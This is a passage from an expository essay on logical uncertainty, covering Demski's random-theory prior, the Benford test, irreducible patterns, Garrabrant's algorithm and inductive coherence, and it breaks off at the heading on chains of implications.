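It remains to find such a φ and ψ. For Peano arithmetic, let φ be "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and let ψ be "Peano arithmetic is still consistent if we add φ as an axiom". If the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the ordinary whole numbers, both sentences are true. Gödel's theorem makes φ independent. The other two sentences are independent for these reasons:

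- Peano arithmetic cannot prove "φ and ψ" or "φ and not ψ", because a proof of either would also yield a proof of φ.
- It cannot refute "φ and ψ", because that sentence is true.
- It cannot refute "φ and not ψ". A refutation would amount to a proof that φ implies ψ. Peano arithmetic with φ as an extra axiom would then prove ψ, which states that this larger theory is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules that out as well.

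We can split "φ and ψ" in the same way, and so on without end. A coherent reasoner therefore needs different probabilities for different independent sentences, some of them very small. Changing the default from day to day would not help, because the program would still give all independent sentences the same probability each day.

### Demski's random theories

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, found a way to assign probabilities that do split correctly. His method builds a random set of sentences, one sentence at a time:

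1. Draw a sentence at random, with short sentences more likely than long ones.
2. If it contradicts the sentences already in the set, throw it away. Otherwise, add it.
3. Repeat this forever.

The probability of φ is the chance that φ is in the set at some point. To apply the method to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, we put its axioms in the set before the first draw. Demski draws the sentences from a simple grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed chance. In a restatement by Hahn, the chance of drawing a sentence is proportional to 2^(−length).

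The resulting probabilities are coherent. A theorem never contradicts a consistent set, so the process never rejects it. Every draw has the same small chance of producing the theorem, so it eventually gets in with probability 1. A refutable sentence contradicts the set from the start and never gets in. For any other sentence ψ, the set eventually includes either ψ or "not ψ", and never both. If φ is in the set, then exactly one of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" also gets in, so their chances add up to the chance of φ.

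To see how the splitting works, suppose the process could draw only four sentences: φ with chance 1/2, "not φ" with chance 1/4, and "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" with chance 1/8 each. The first draw decides whether φ holds, so P(φ) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. If the first draw is φ, ψ is still undecided, and later draws will add one of the two longer sentences, with equal chances. Each longer sentence therefore has probability 1/8 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/8, and the two probabilities add up to P(φ).

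Nobody can run this process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. Demski gives an algorithm that approaches the right values. To estimate P(φ), it runs repeated rounds, each starting with an empty set. In each round it draws sentences until it gets φ or "not φ", then records which one it got. After each draw it searches for a contradiction for a limited time, which increases every round, and removes the new sentence if it finds one. Any contradiction has a finite proof, so the share of rounds with an undetected contradiction shrinks towards zero, and the share of rounds that end in φ approaches P(φ).

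Garrabrant later worked with Demski and Benja Fallenstein on a version that draws random computer programs instead of single sentences and treats each program's output as a list of sentences. A short program can print an infinite list, so one draw can add infinitely many axioms, provided they are all consistent with the set so far. This version appears in a post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series.

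### What a limit leaves open

Demski's algorithm is coherent in the limit, which plain proof search can never be. But coherence in the limit doesn't restrict the probabilities a reasoner gives on any particular day. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with a program, prg, that takes a number and returns a number. The sentences "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" cannot both be true, but a reasoner that is coherent in the limit may still give both of them 100% until the day it finishes running prg on 7. Plain proof search with d = 1 makes the same mistake.

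If a reasoner is coherent in the limit, we can replace its probabilities for any sentences with arbitrary numbers, for any finite time we choose for each sentence. The new reasoner is also coherent in the limit, because every sentence still settles on the same value as before. For claims about a digit of π, we can use arbitrary numbers until the program has computed the digit. The reasoner could therefore give 100% to each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit for longer than anyone could watch.

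This can happen even when an algorithm isn't designed to reason badly. In the early rounds of Demski's algorithm, the searches for contradictions are too short to find any, so the estimate for φ depends only on how often the algorithm draws φ compared with "not φ". Suppose the grammar puts "not" at the front of a sentence with probability 0.2. Then "not φ" is a fifth as likely as φ, so about five rounds in six end in φ. "prg(7)=0" and "prg(7)=1" therefore each get a probability of about 0.83, although a coherent reasoner could not give them more than 1 in total.

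Demski expected his approximations to behave better than this once the searches were longer. If a sentence's proof is too long for the algorithm to find, the algorithm treats the sentence like an independent one and bases its probability on how well it fits the facts and connections found so far. He thought, for instance, that a claim about all numbers would tend to become more probable as more of its instances were found to be true, but said he could not make this precise without further assumptions. He did not claim to have solved the problem of logical omniscience. His approximations may well be reasonable at some stage, but their coherence in the limit is not evidence that they are.

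One could require the reasoner to give probability 1 on day n to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. *Inductive Coherence* considers this requirement and finds that it has the same problem, because the reasoner can still assign any probability to a sentence until it reaches the proof. Plain proof search meets the requirement by definition. A person who can see that prg(7) has only one value would keep the two probabilities from adding up to more than 1 long before running the program, which suggests requiring some coherence at finite times.

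### Harder questions on later days

Garrabrant's remedy also replaces the single sentence judged over many days with an infinite sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, where only φ_n is judged on day n. The values P_n(φ_n) are called diagonal probabilities because they lie on the diagonal of a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

Suppose, for example, that the shortest proof or refutation has 10 characters for φ_1, 100 for φ_2, 1,000 for φ_3 and so on, and that φ_1 is true while φ_2 and φ_3 are false. Plain proof search then gives these answers, with the diagonal in bold:

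| Sentence | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_1 | **d** | d | d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| φ_2 | d | **d** | d | d | 0 | 0 |
| φ_3 | d | d | **d** | d | d | 0 |

Every row ends with the right answer, but every entry on the diagonal is d. By day 1,000 the program has settled only three of the first thousand sentences, and it falls further behind after that.

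The digits of π provide a real sequence of this kind. *Logical Induction* takes φ_n to be "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", where Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(1,1) is 3, Ack(2,2) is 7 and Ack(3,3) is 61, but Ack(4,4) is 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3, and no computer will ever reach that digit by calculating all the earlier ones. The sequence of sentences is still efficiently computable, because a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n. It only has to write the definition of the digit, not compute it.

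All these sentences are decidable, so plain proof search will eventually give each of them a 1 or a 0. But by day n it has checked only proofs of up to n characters. Unless there is a shortcut for determining remote digits of π, no proof that short can settle φ_n, so the program's diagonal answer is d every day. Nobody has proved that no such shortcut exists, but it is a very plausible assumption.

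A variation on the earlier program D gives a sequence where we need no such assumption. For each n, let D_n be a program that searches all strings of up to n characters for a proof of "D_n outputs 0", then outputs 1 if it finds one and 0 if it doesn't. If D_n found a proof, it would output 1, and Peano arithmetic would both prove and refute the same sentence. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, D_n finds nothing and outputs 0. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove "D_n outputs 0" by tracing the program's steps, but every proof has more than n characters. So every sentence in this sequence is a theorem, but plain proof search assigns d to each one on its day. This short argument shows that they are all true, so it seems fair to expect a good reasoner to eventually give them probabilities close to 1.

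For the digits of π, the diagonal probabilities should approach 1/10. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* proposes this standard for sentences saying that a remote digit is a 5. Plain proof search with d = 1/10 meets it, but only by luck. If we replace "is a 7" with "is not a 7", the probabilities should approach 9/10, and with "is even", they should approach 1/2. The program would output 1/10 in all three cases. No single default suits all three sequences, so on the diagonal a reasoner has to distinguish between sentences that it can't decide.

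Much earlier work defined the probability of a sentence as the limit of a program's answers, which leaves only the independent sentences in doubt. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) instead requires the program to answer within a bounded time, which makes the decidable sentences difficult again. The paper tries this out on the first digits of certain huge powers of 3.

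*Logical Induction* argues that it makes little difference whether we ask about the nth sentence on day n, ask on day 2n, or expect an answer by day n/2, as long as we test the reasoner on every efficiently computable sequence. Suppose φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is such a sequence. Then φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, ..., which keeps only the sentences whose numbers are squares, is one too. A program can still write its nth member in time polynomial in n, because a polynomial in n² is also a polynomial in n. If we ask about the nth member of this new sequence on day n, then on day 100 we ask about sentence 10,000 of the old one. So a reasoner that eventually does well on the nth sentence on day n, for every such sequence, also does well at this faster pace and at any other pace that a polynomial describes.

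But the sequences need some restriction. A reader commenting on *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* points out that someone could choose only the positions where the digit of π is a 5. Every sentence in that sequence would be true, but a reasoner that can't compute the digits couldn't tell it from a sequence in which one sentence in ten is true. Requiring the sequence to be efficiently computable rules this out, as long as there is no quick way to find remote 5s. If there is one, the person choosing the positions can use it, but the reasoner can be expected to discover it too and stop answering 1/10.

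## What probability fits a sentence there is no time to decide?

For remote digits of π, 1/10 seems the right probability because each digit appears to turn up about a tenth of the time. In 2014, Scott Garrabrant began looking for a program that could find and use such frequencies by itself. As his *History of the Development of Logical Induction* recounts, he chose a sequence of claims about the first digits of enormous numbers to test candidate programs on.

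### Enormous powers of 3

The numbers come from a notation with arrows. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3^3 = 27. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it. With two arrows, 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. With three, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents 3^(3^(3^...)) containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. For n arrows we write 3↑ⁿ3. The exact rules, for n and k greater than 1 in the last line, are:

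- 3↑¹k = 3^k
- 3↑ⁿ1 = 3
- 3↑ⁿk = 3↑ⁿ⁻¹(3↑ⁿ(k−1))

All the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are powers of 3. Their last digits are easy to find because the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the order 3, 9, 7, 1, and every 3↑ⁿ3 ends in 7. First digits are much harder. For 3^27, multiplying 27 by log10(3) gives about 12.882, so the number is about 10^12.882, or 7.6 × 10^12, and begins with 7. Only the part after the decimal point, 0.882, affects the first digit. To find that part for 3↑↑↑3 in the same way, we would need to know log10(3) to about as many decimal places as the exponent has digits, and the exponent is itself a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will ever know the first digit of 3↑↑↑3.

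### Benford's law

Under Benford's law, the first digit in many naturally occurring collections of numbers is d with frequency log10(1 + 1/d). A 1 comes first about 30% of the time, a 2 about 18% and a 9 about 5%, according to *New paper* (2015), a short summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

The law is a theorem for the powers of 3. 3^k begins with a 1 exactly when the fractional part of k × log10(3) is less than log10(2). Because log10(3) is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k grows, so the share that falls below log10(2) approaches log10(2), or about 0.301. Six of the first 20 powers of 3 begin with a 1, which is already close to this limit.

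That theorem covers the powers of 3 as a whole. The numbers 3↑ⁿ3 are a very sparse subset of these powers, and a subset can have different first-digit frequencies, as the subset of powers beginning with 9 does. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 follow Benford's law. They think this is likely but not very important, since any other sequence that grows fast enough and follows the law could be used instead.

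### The Benford test

The test uses a numbered list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... of all sentences in the language of set theory. The theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for almost all ordinary mathematical proofs. Given a number N, the reasoner must return a probability for φ_N within a time limit that depends on N. N is therefore both the sentence's position in the list and the day, so the answers are the diagonal probabilities P_N(φ_N).

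Only a few sentences in the list are about the numbers 3↑ⁿ3. Let s_n be the position in the list of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 1". A reasoner passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the sentence at position s_n approaches log10(2) as n grows.

The time limit depends on a function T(N), which can be any increasing function between N and 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. The reasoner may take up to a constant multiple of R(N) = T(N)·N⁴·log T(N) steps. Even k = 2 allows towers of exponents, but k stays fixed while the number of arrows in the sentences keeps growing, so the numbers eventually become far too large to calculate in time. Without a limit, a reasoner could work out each digit and answer 0 or 1, and 0.301 would be a poor answer.

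Plain proof search with a default probability of log10(2) passes this test, provided that T(N) allows enough time for the search and the first digits have no unexpectedly short proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that passing is easy if the programmer writes in the right number, but they wanted a program that finds it on its own.

As with the digits of π, no single default suits every question. For "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is a 2", the probability should approach log10(3/2), about 0.176, but plain proof search gives 0.301 again. A better test has to cover many sequences at once, which requires a general account of when a frequency is the right probability.

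### Why a frequency is not enough

The probability that seems natural for a sentence depends on which class of sentences we compare it with. If 25% of the sentences in a class have been true, a probability near 0.25 seems natural, but the same sentence belongs to many other classes. Suppose the odd-numbered sentences in a sequence each claim that a particular remote digit of π is a 7, and the even-numbered ones each claim that a particular remote digit is not a 7. If the digits have their expected frequencies, half of all these sentences are true. But nobody who had noticed the alternation would answer 1/2, because checking whether a sentence's number is odd takes almost no time, and the frequency of true sentences is 1/10 among the odd-numbered ones and 9/10 among the even-numbered ones.

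A frequency is therefore a good probability only if no quick test picks out a subsequence with a different frequency. The Benford sentences are conjectured to meet this condition, but nobody has proved it, and it would not follow even if the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 obeyed Benford's law.

When Garrabrant first presented the test on a forum, it used the numbers n↑ⁿn. One reader doubted that the test was a reasonable demand at every level of computing power. The reader pointed out that these numbers are even whenever n is even, and that a reasoner with more time might find other patterns that justify a better answer than 0.301. Garrabrant replied that whether a number is even has little to do with its first digit. He believed that the sequence was pseudorandom, but said that anyone who disagreed could use another sequence that they believed was pseudorandom.

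The one pattern that mattered in the original sequence was that when n is a power of 10, n↑ⁿn is too, so it begins with a 1. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* uses 3↑ⁿ3 instead to avoid these cases.

Garrabrant's reply preserves the idea of the test but does not show that 0.301 is right for this sequence. The reader was also correct that a sequence may look random to a reasoner with little time and predictable to one with more, so a precise standard has to specify how much time the tests for patterns may take.

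### Irreducible patterns

Garrabrant and colleagues do this by defining an irreducible pattern. Let S be an infinite set of positions in the list of sentences. S is an irreducible pattern with probability p if it meets three conditions:

1. The theory decides φ_N for every N in S.
2. Some program recognizes the members of S, taking at most T(N) steps to accept each member N.
3. There is a constant c such that, for every program W and every m ≥ 3 for which W accepts at least m members of S within the time limit, |r(m, W) − p| < c·k(W)·√(log log m)/√m.

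The symbols in the inequality have these meanings:

- W is a quick test. It may take T(N) steps on the number N, and the members of S that it accepts form a subsequence.
- m is the number of sentences we have counted, starting from the beginning of that subsequence.
- r(m, W) is the share of theorems among those m sentences.
- k(W) is the length of the program W in bits.
- c is a single number that has to work for every W and every m. It leaves room for flukes near the start.

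The logarithms here are natural. The condition starts at m = 3 because log log 2 is negative and has no real square root.

As m grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards 0, so the limiting frequency must be p for every quick test. The table shows how fast this happens. The last column is for a 20-bit test with c = 1.

| m | √(log log m)/√m | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1236 | 2.47 |
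| 10,000 | 0.0149 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0016 | 0.03 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00017 | 0.003 |

Allowing a gap of 2.47 is no restriction, since two numbers between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1. After 10,000 sentences, half of the sentences tested could still be true when p is 0.301. After a million, the share of true ones would have to lie between about 0.27 and 0.33.

The bound includes the length of W because a long program can produce impressive results without having found a pattern. For example, W might contain a list of 1,000 positions where the sentence is true. Every sentence it accepts is true, but the list doesn't help with any other sentence. Such a list takes at least about 1,000 bits. For a program that long and m = 1,000, the allowed gap is about 44 if c is 1, so the definition does not count the list as evidence of a pattern.

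The square roots come from how coin tosses vary. After m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the share of heads typically differs from p by about √(p(1−p)/m). But if the tosses go on forever, the gap will exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√m infinitely often, by the law of the iterated logarithm. A bound proportional to 1/√m would therefore wrongly reject real coins. Multiplying it by √(log log m) makes it just large enough to avoid this.

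Garrabrant and colleagues prove that real coins do pass. If independent tosses decided which sentences in S were theorems, S would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1. The difficulty is that the bound has to hold for infinitely many programs W, and with so many tests, some might succeed by luck. To deal with this, they sort the programs into groups by length:

- Group ℓ contains the programs with at least 2^ℓ but fewer than 2^(ℓ+1) bits. There are at most 4^(2^ℓ) of these.
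- With a large enough c, the chance that any given program in the group breaks the bound is at most ε^(2^ℓ), where ε can be as small as we like.
- The chance that at least one program in the group breaks the bound is therefore at most (4ε)^(2^ℓ).

If ε is 0.01, the chances for the first three groups are at most 0.04, 0.0016 and 0.0000026, and the total over all groups is less than 0.042. A larger c makes the total as small as we like. There are more long programs than short ones, but the bound is looser for them, so each program's chance of breaking it falls faster with length than the number of programs rises.

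Algorithmic randomness, the general mathematical theory of random-looking sequences, usually considers every test that a computer can carry out, with no time limit. Such tests would be too powerful here because the logical theory proves or refutes every sentence in S. A program with no time limit could search for a proof or refutation of each sentence and accept only the theorems, and no set S with p strictly between 0 and 1 could pass that test.

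### The generalized test

A reasoner passes the generalized Benford test if, for every irreducible pattern S with probability p, the probability it gives to φ_N approaches p as N increases through the members of S. It must do this without being given the patterns or their probabilities.

No method could meet this demand if infinitely many sentences belonged to two irreducible patterns with different probabilities. The definition rules that out. If two patterns have infinitely many sentences in common, a quick test can pick out the shared sentences from either pattern. The fraction of them that are theorems must then approach each pattern's probability, so the two probabilities are equal.

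Suppose that for each digit d from 1 to 9, the sentences "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is d" form an irreducible pattern with the probability given by Benford's law. A reasoner that passes the test must then learn all nine values. These add up to log10(2/1 × 3/2 × ... × 10/9) = log10(10) = 1, so the reasoner's probabilities for the nine possible first digits will approach a total of 1, as coherence would require. Coherence is not part of the test, but frequencies obey the laws of probability, so probabilities that match frequencies partly obey them too.

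The test also covers sequences that contain only theorems. If a program can quickly recognize the members of such a sequence, the sequence is an irreducible pattern with probability 1, because every selection from it consists of theorems. The earlier sequence "D_n outputs 0" is an example. A reasoner that passes the generalized test must eventually give these sentences probabilities near 1, even though it has not had time to prove them. Plain proof search can do this only if d is 1, but with that value it fails on the first digits.

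### A design that rewarded the wrong thing

One early attempt to pass the test borrowed from Solomonoff induction, a method of predicting a sequence by considering all the programs that could have produced it and giving more weight to shorter ones. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes the attempt for a sequence of bits, in which a 1 could stand for a theorem. To predict bit N, the procedure does the following:

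1. It runs a slow but reliable program for long enough to obtain the first n bits, where n is much smaller than N.
2. It draws programs at random, with short ones much more likely than long ones, until it finds one that reproduces all n bits quickly enough.
3. It runs that program to get a guess at bit N.

The programs it draws may toss coins. The chance that the final guess is a 1 serves as the probability.

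Garrabrant had a plausible reason to expect this to work. Suppose some program does well in general but gives poor probabilities for the Benford sentences. A modified version could answer 1 with probability 0.301 on those sentences and otherwise behave as before. The procedure draws the modified version less often because it is longer, but this disadvantage is fixed. Its advantage in reproducing the bits for the Benford sentences grows without limit as more of those bits come in, so it should eventually outweigh the original.

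The flaw is that a program survives only if it gets all the bits right together, which can make it worthwhile to link one answer to another. Another post in the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series constructs a sequence where this happens. It uses a function f whose values are 0 or 1. Computing f(n) takes 2^n steps, and to anyone with less time, f(n) looks like the toss of a coin that gives 1 with probability 1/3. The sequence has these bits:

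- Position 2k holds f(2k).
- Position 2k+1 holds 1 if exactly one of f(2k+1) and f(10^k) is 1, and otherwise holds 0.

For k = 3, position 7 depends on f(7) and f(1000), and position 1000 holds f(1000). Suppose a program may take N² steps to predict position N. At position 7 it has 49 steps, fewer than the 128 that f(7) requires. The right probability of a 1 is therefore the chance that exactly one of two coins gives 1, when each does so with probability 1/3, which is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. At position 1000 the program has a million steps, which is enough to compute f(7) but far too few for f(1000), so the right probability is 1/3.

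But a program that has reached position 1000 can also look up its own guess at position 7. Suppose f(7) is 0, which means positions 7 and 1000 hold the same bit. If the guess at position 7 was wrong, the procedure will reject the program whatever it answers now. If the guess was right, repeating it will be right again. So the programs that do best repeat their earlier guess, and since they guessed 1 with probability 4/9 at position 7, they also answer 1 with probability 4/9 at position 1000. If f(7) is 1, the programs that do best reverse their guess, so they answer 1 with probability 5/9. The procedure's probability therefore keeps switching between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles on 1/3.

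The procedure strongly favors programs that link their guesses. A program that guesses each bit independently, with the right probabilities of 4/9 and 1/3, has only a 1/3 or 2/3 chance of being right at position 1000, depending on the bit, even if it was right at position 7. A linking program that was right at position 7 is certain to be right at position 1000. Each such pair of positions therefore makes the linking program at least 1.5 times as likely to survive, and 20 pairs make it more than 3,000 times as likely.

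The same thing can happen with the Benford sentences. Take a smaller and a much larger number of the form 3↑ⁿ3, and consider the sentence "the smaller number starts with a 1 if and only if the larger one does". Its probability should be 0.301² + 0.699², about 0.58. Once there is time to compute the smaller number's first digit, linked guesses would move the probability that the larger number starts with a 1 to 0.58 or 0.42, when it should stay at 0.301.

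A sensible reasoner that learns f(7) would revise its guess about position 7. The procedure cannot revise a recorded guess, so it favors programs that adjust the new answer to fit the old one. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant describes the problem as trying to stay consistent with "its past dumber self". He suggests combining predictions only if they had the same amount of computing time, but he had no positive results about this approach.

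Garrabrant also did not prove that the original design fails on the full list of sentences. After a reader found a gap in his first counterexample, he repaired it by limiting the list to two kinds of sentences. He saw no reason to think the design would do better on all sentences, since it does not depend on which sentences it has to predict.

### An algorithm that passes

Garrabrant found a program that passes the test in March 2015, after his group had failed for about six months. He later called the program "really hacky and ugly". The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published assigns a probability to each sentence separately, by searching for a class of similar sentences that are true with a stable frequency.

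To choose a probability for φ_N, the algorithm considers the candidates 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It also considers pairs of programs, X and Y, each at most log N bits long, that accept the number N within T(N) steps. X represents a class of sentences that includes φ_N, such as "claims that 3↑ⁿ3 begins with a 1". Y represents a test that might pick out part of the class where the frequency of true sentences is different.

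For each pair, the algorithm goes through the numbers from 1 to N and finds those that both programs accept. For each of these it spends up to T(N) steps looking for a proof or refutation of the sentence, and it stops counting at the first one it can't settle. Let Q be how many sentences it has settled and F the share of them that are theorems. Writing K(X) and K(Y) for the lengths of the programs in bits, the algorithm gives each candidate probability P the score

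B_N(X, Y, P) = max( K(X), |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)) ).

Low scores are better. The fraction comes from rearranging the inequality for irreducible patterns to find how large the constant c would have to be to allow the gap between F and P. A score is therefore low if X is short and P is close to the observed frequency.

The algorithm returns a P that achieves

min over P of max over Y of min over X of B_N(X, Y, P).

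The first step in calculating this is to find the X that gives the lowest score for a given P and Y. The second is to find the Y for which this lowest score is highest, which is the most damaging test of P. The last is to choose the P that does best against its most damaging test.

Suppose, for example, that X has 30 bits, Y has 5 bits, and 30% of the sentences that both accept are theorems. The score is the larger of the fraction and 30, the length of X. For P = 0.3, the fraction is 0, so the score is 30. For P = 0.5, the fraction is about 2.7 when Q is 10,000, about 25 when Q is a million and about 234 when Q is 100 million. This pair of programs therefore doesn't distinguish between 0.3 and 0.5 until Q reaches about 1.5 million.

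The alternating claims about π show why the algorithm needs Y. If X accepts the whole sequence and Y accepts everything, the observed frequency F is about 1/2, so P = 1/2 fits. But if φ_N is one of the odd-numbered sentences, the algorithm also considers a Y that accepts only those. Then F is about 1/10, and the score for 1/2 rises as the evidence accumulates. If the odd-numbered claims form an irreducible pattern, no short X can keep that score low, because any further selection from them also has a frequency near 1/10.

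### Why it works

Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognizes its members. The proof compares the score of the right answer with the scores of wrong ones.

The right answer has a bounded score. If X is Z, then for any Y, the sentences that both programs accept are a selection from S. By the definition of an irreducible pattern, the frequency of truth among them is close enough to p to keep the fraction below a constant. The length of Z is also constant, so there is a number C such that, for every N in S, the candidate closest to p scores less than C against every Y.

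Now suppose an answer differs from p by at least some fixed amount, such as 0.01, and let Y be Z. If X has C bits or more, its length alone makes the score at least C. Only finitely many programs are shorter. For each of them, the sentences that both X and Z accept are again a selection from S, so F approaches p and stays away from the wrong answer. √Q keeps growing, so the fraction eventually exceeds C. Therefore, for all large enough N in S, every answer that is wrong by 0.01 or more scores worse than the one closest to p. The same holds for any positive margin, so the algorithm's answers approach p.

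Q keeps growing because both programs must accept N. A program X that accepts only finitely many members of S might produce a misleading frequency from a handful of cases, but it doesn't accept N when N is a large enough member of S, so the algorithm then ignores it.

Stopping at the first unsettled sentence also avoids a bias. Suppose that, in some class, proofs of the theorems are much shorter than refutations of the false sentences. At any given time, the algorithm would have settled a larger share of the theorems than of the false sentences, so counting every settled sentence would overestimate the frequency of theorems. Because it stops early, the algorithm instead counts an unbroken run of sentences from the beginning.

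The drawback of this rule is that a single independent sentence in a class stops the count forever. *Benford Test with Gaps* proposes a version of the test for sequences that include such sentences. If a third of the sentences are true, a third false and a third undecidable, with no quick way to tell them apart, the probabilities would have to approach the range from 1/3 to 2/3. The post reports no known algorithm that does this in general. It also proves that no reasoner can always meet the stricter requirement of exactly 1/2, the fraction of decidable sentences that are true.

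### What it costs to run

The running time is of order T(N)·N⁴·log T(N). There are about N candidate probabilities, at most about N programs Y, at most about N programs X, and up to N earlier sentences to check for each combination, which makes up to about N⁴ rounds. In each round the algorithm simulates other programs for up to T(N) steps, which takes about T(N)·log T(N) steps. For N = 1,000 and T(N) = N², the formula gives roughly 2 × 10^19 steps, or more than 600 years at a billion steps per second.

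Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to show that some program can meet the standard for all of set theory at once, and they do not claim that the algorithm is practical. Even a much faster computer would not help much on the Benford sentences, because the algorithm can learn the frequency 0.301 only from first digits it has already settled, and the only known first digits in the sequence are those of 3↑3 and 3↑↑3. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* also guarantees that the algorithm passes the Benford test only if the Benford sentences are an irreducible pattern with probability log10(2).

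The forum reader's doubt about computing power applies here in another way. The reasoner has R(N) steps, more than the T(N) steps allowed to the tests W. Suppose no test that takes T(N) steps can distinguish the truth values in some sequence from random ones, but a program could compute them in R(N) steps. To pass the generalized test, the reasoner would still have to answer p, although it had enough time to compute the correct 0 or 1.

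Other methods can learn the same kind of frequency. Later in 2015, Garrabrant found what he considered a much cleaner algorithm, which combines the predictions of many hypotheses, none of which has to make a prediction on any given day. Vanessa Kosoy's *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* proves a similar result for predictors judged by their average error. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues obtain pseudorandom frequencies from a condition on betting.

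### One sentence at a time

The generalized test, which is about sequences, also has a consequence for single sentences. From any sentence ψ, we can form the equivalent sentences "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on. If ψ is a theorem, they all are, so they form an irreducible pattern with probability 1, and the algorithm's answers approach 1. If ψ is refutable, the answers approach 0.

If ψ is independent, the sequence is not an irreducible pattern, because the theory decides none of its members. Garrabrant and colleagues could not say whether the algorithm's answers settle on any values in this case, let alone coherent ones. They left open whether any program could pass the generalized test and also settle on coherent probabilities. By the summer of 2015, Garrabrant had one algorithm that did well on pseudorandom sentences and another, based on Demski's random theories, whose probabilities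 were coherent in the limit. His next goal was to find a single algorithm that did both.

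## Must probabilities respect logical relations before they are proved?

The prg(7) example showed that a reasoner can be coherent in the limit and still give 100% to two sentences that exclude each other. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also ask for approximate coherence, meaning that the probabilities of sentences known to exclude one another should sum to at most 1, even while all of them are undecided.

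Hacking asked a reasoner to respect only the logical relations it has already proved. That is enough for prg(7), because the proof that it cannot have two values is short. But suppose someone has a quick method for rewriting programs. Each rewritten program provably gives the same output as its original, but the proofs soon become too long for anyone to find. After checking many pairs, a sensible person would expect the next pair to agree, and would give "the original outputs 1" and "the rewritten program outputs 1" about the same probability. Hacking's rule does not require this until the person has proved that the two outputs are the same.

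### From uniform to inductive coherence

In the summer of 2015, Garrabrant proposed a stronger rule, which he called uniform coherence, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Connection to Random Logical Extensions*. Under this rule, the final probabilities should be coherent, and the reasoner should also respect relations between sentences before reaching those probabilities.

His first definition, from August 2015, followed the Benford test. Each sentence received one probability, and its position in a list of all sentences determined how long the reasoner had to think. About two weeks later he replaced this definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty Uniform Coherence 2*. The new version allows any program that prints an endless list of sentences, however slowly. On day t, the reasoner assigns a probability to the last sentence the program has printed by step t. If the program is slow, the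 same sentence stays current for many days, so the reasoner has more time to notice patterns that take longer to write down.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares renamed the idea in *Inductive Coherence* and stated it for efficiently computable sequences. Write ⊥ for a contradiction such as "0=1". A reasoner is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

1. P_n(⊥) approaches 0.
2. P_n(φ_n) approaches some value whenever φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... is an efficiently computable sequence and the theory proves that each sentence implies the next.
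3. P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) + P_n(χ_n) approaches 1 whenever the three sequences are efficiently computable and the theory proves, for every n, that exactly one of φ_n, ψ_n and χ_n is true.

The proofs must exist, but the reasoner doesn't need to have found them, and their lengths can grow as fast as you like.

### What the triples imply

The third condition also applies to pairs and single sentences, because ⊥ can fill any unused place in a triple. The table shows some consequences for efficiently computable sequences.

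| Relation that the theory proves | Triple | Result as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| φ_n is true | φ_n, ⊥, ⊥ | P_n(φ_n) approaches 1 |
| None needed | φ_n, not φ_n, ⊥ | P_n(φ_n) + P_n(not φ_n) approaches 1 |
| φ_n and ψ_n exclude each other | φ_n, ψ_n, neither | Any excess of P_n(φ_n) + P_n(ψ_n) over 1 shrinks to 0 |
| φ_n implies ψ_n | φ_n, "ψ_n and not φ_n", not ψ_n | Any excess of P_n(φ_n) over P_n(ψ_n) shrinks to 0 |

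The first row applies to the earlier theorems "D_n outputs 0", which have no proof of n characters or fewer. An inductively coherent reasoner must give them probabilities near 1 on day n, for all large enough n. The last row applies to the rewritten programs. If φ_n and ψ_n are equivalent, the row applies in both directions, so the difference between their probabilities approaches 0.

Triples are also enough to handle longer lists of alternatives. Suppose that exactly one of α, β, γ and δ is true. The condition applies to three groups:

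- α, β and "γ or δ" have probabilities that add up to about 1.
- γ, δ and "neither γ nor δ" also add up to about 1.
- "γ or δ" and "neither γ nor δ" add up to about 1, with ⊥ as the third member.

Adding the first two totals and subtracting the last leaves P(α) + P(β) + P(γ) + P(δ), so this sum must be about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Repeating the argument extends the result to any fixed number of alternatives, such as the ten possible values of a distant digit of π.

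### Chains of implications

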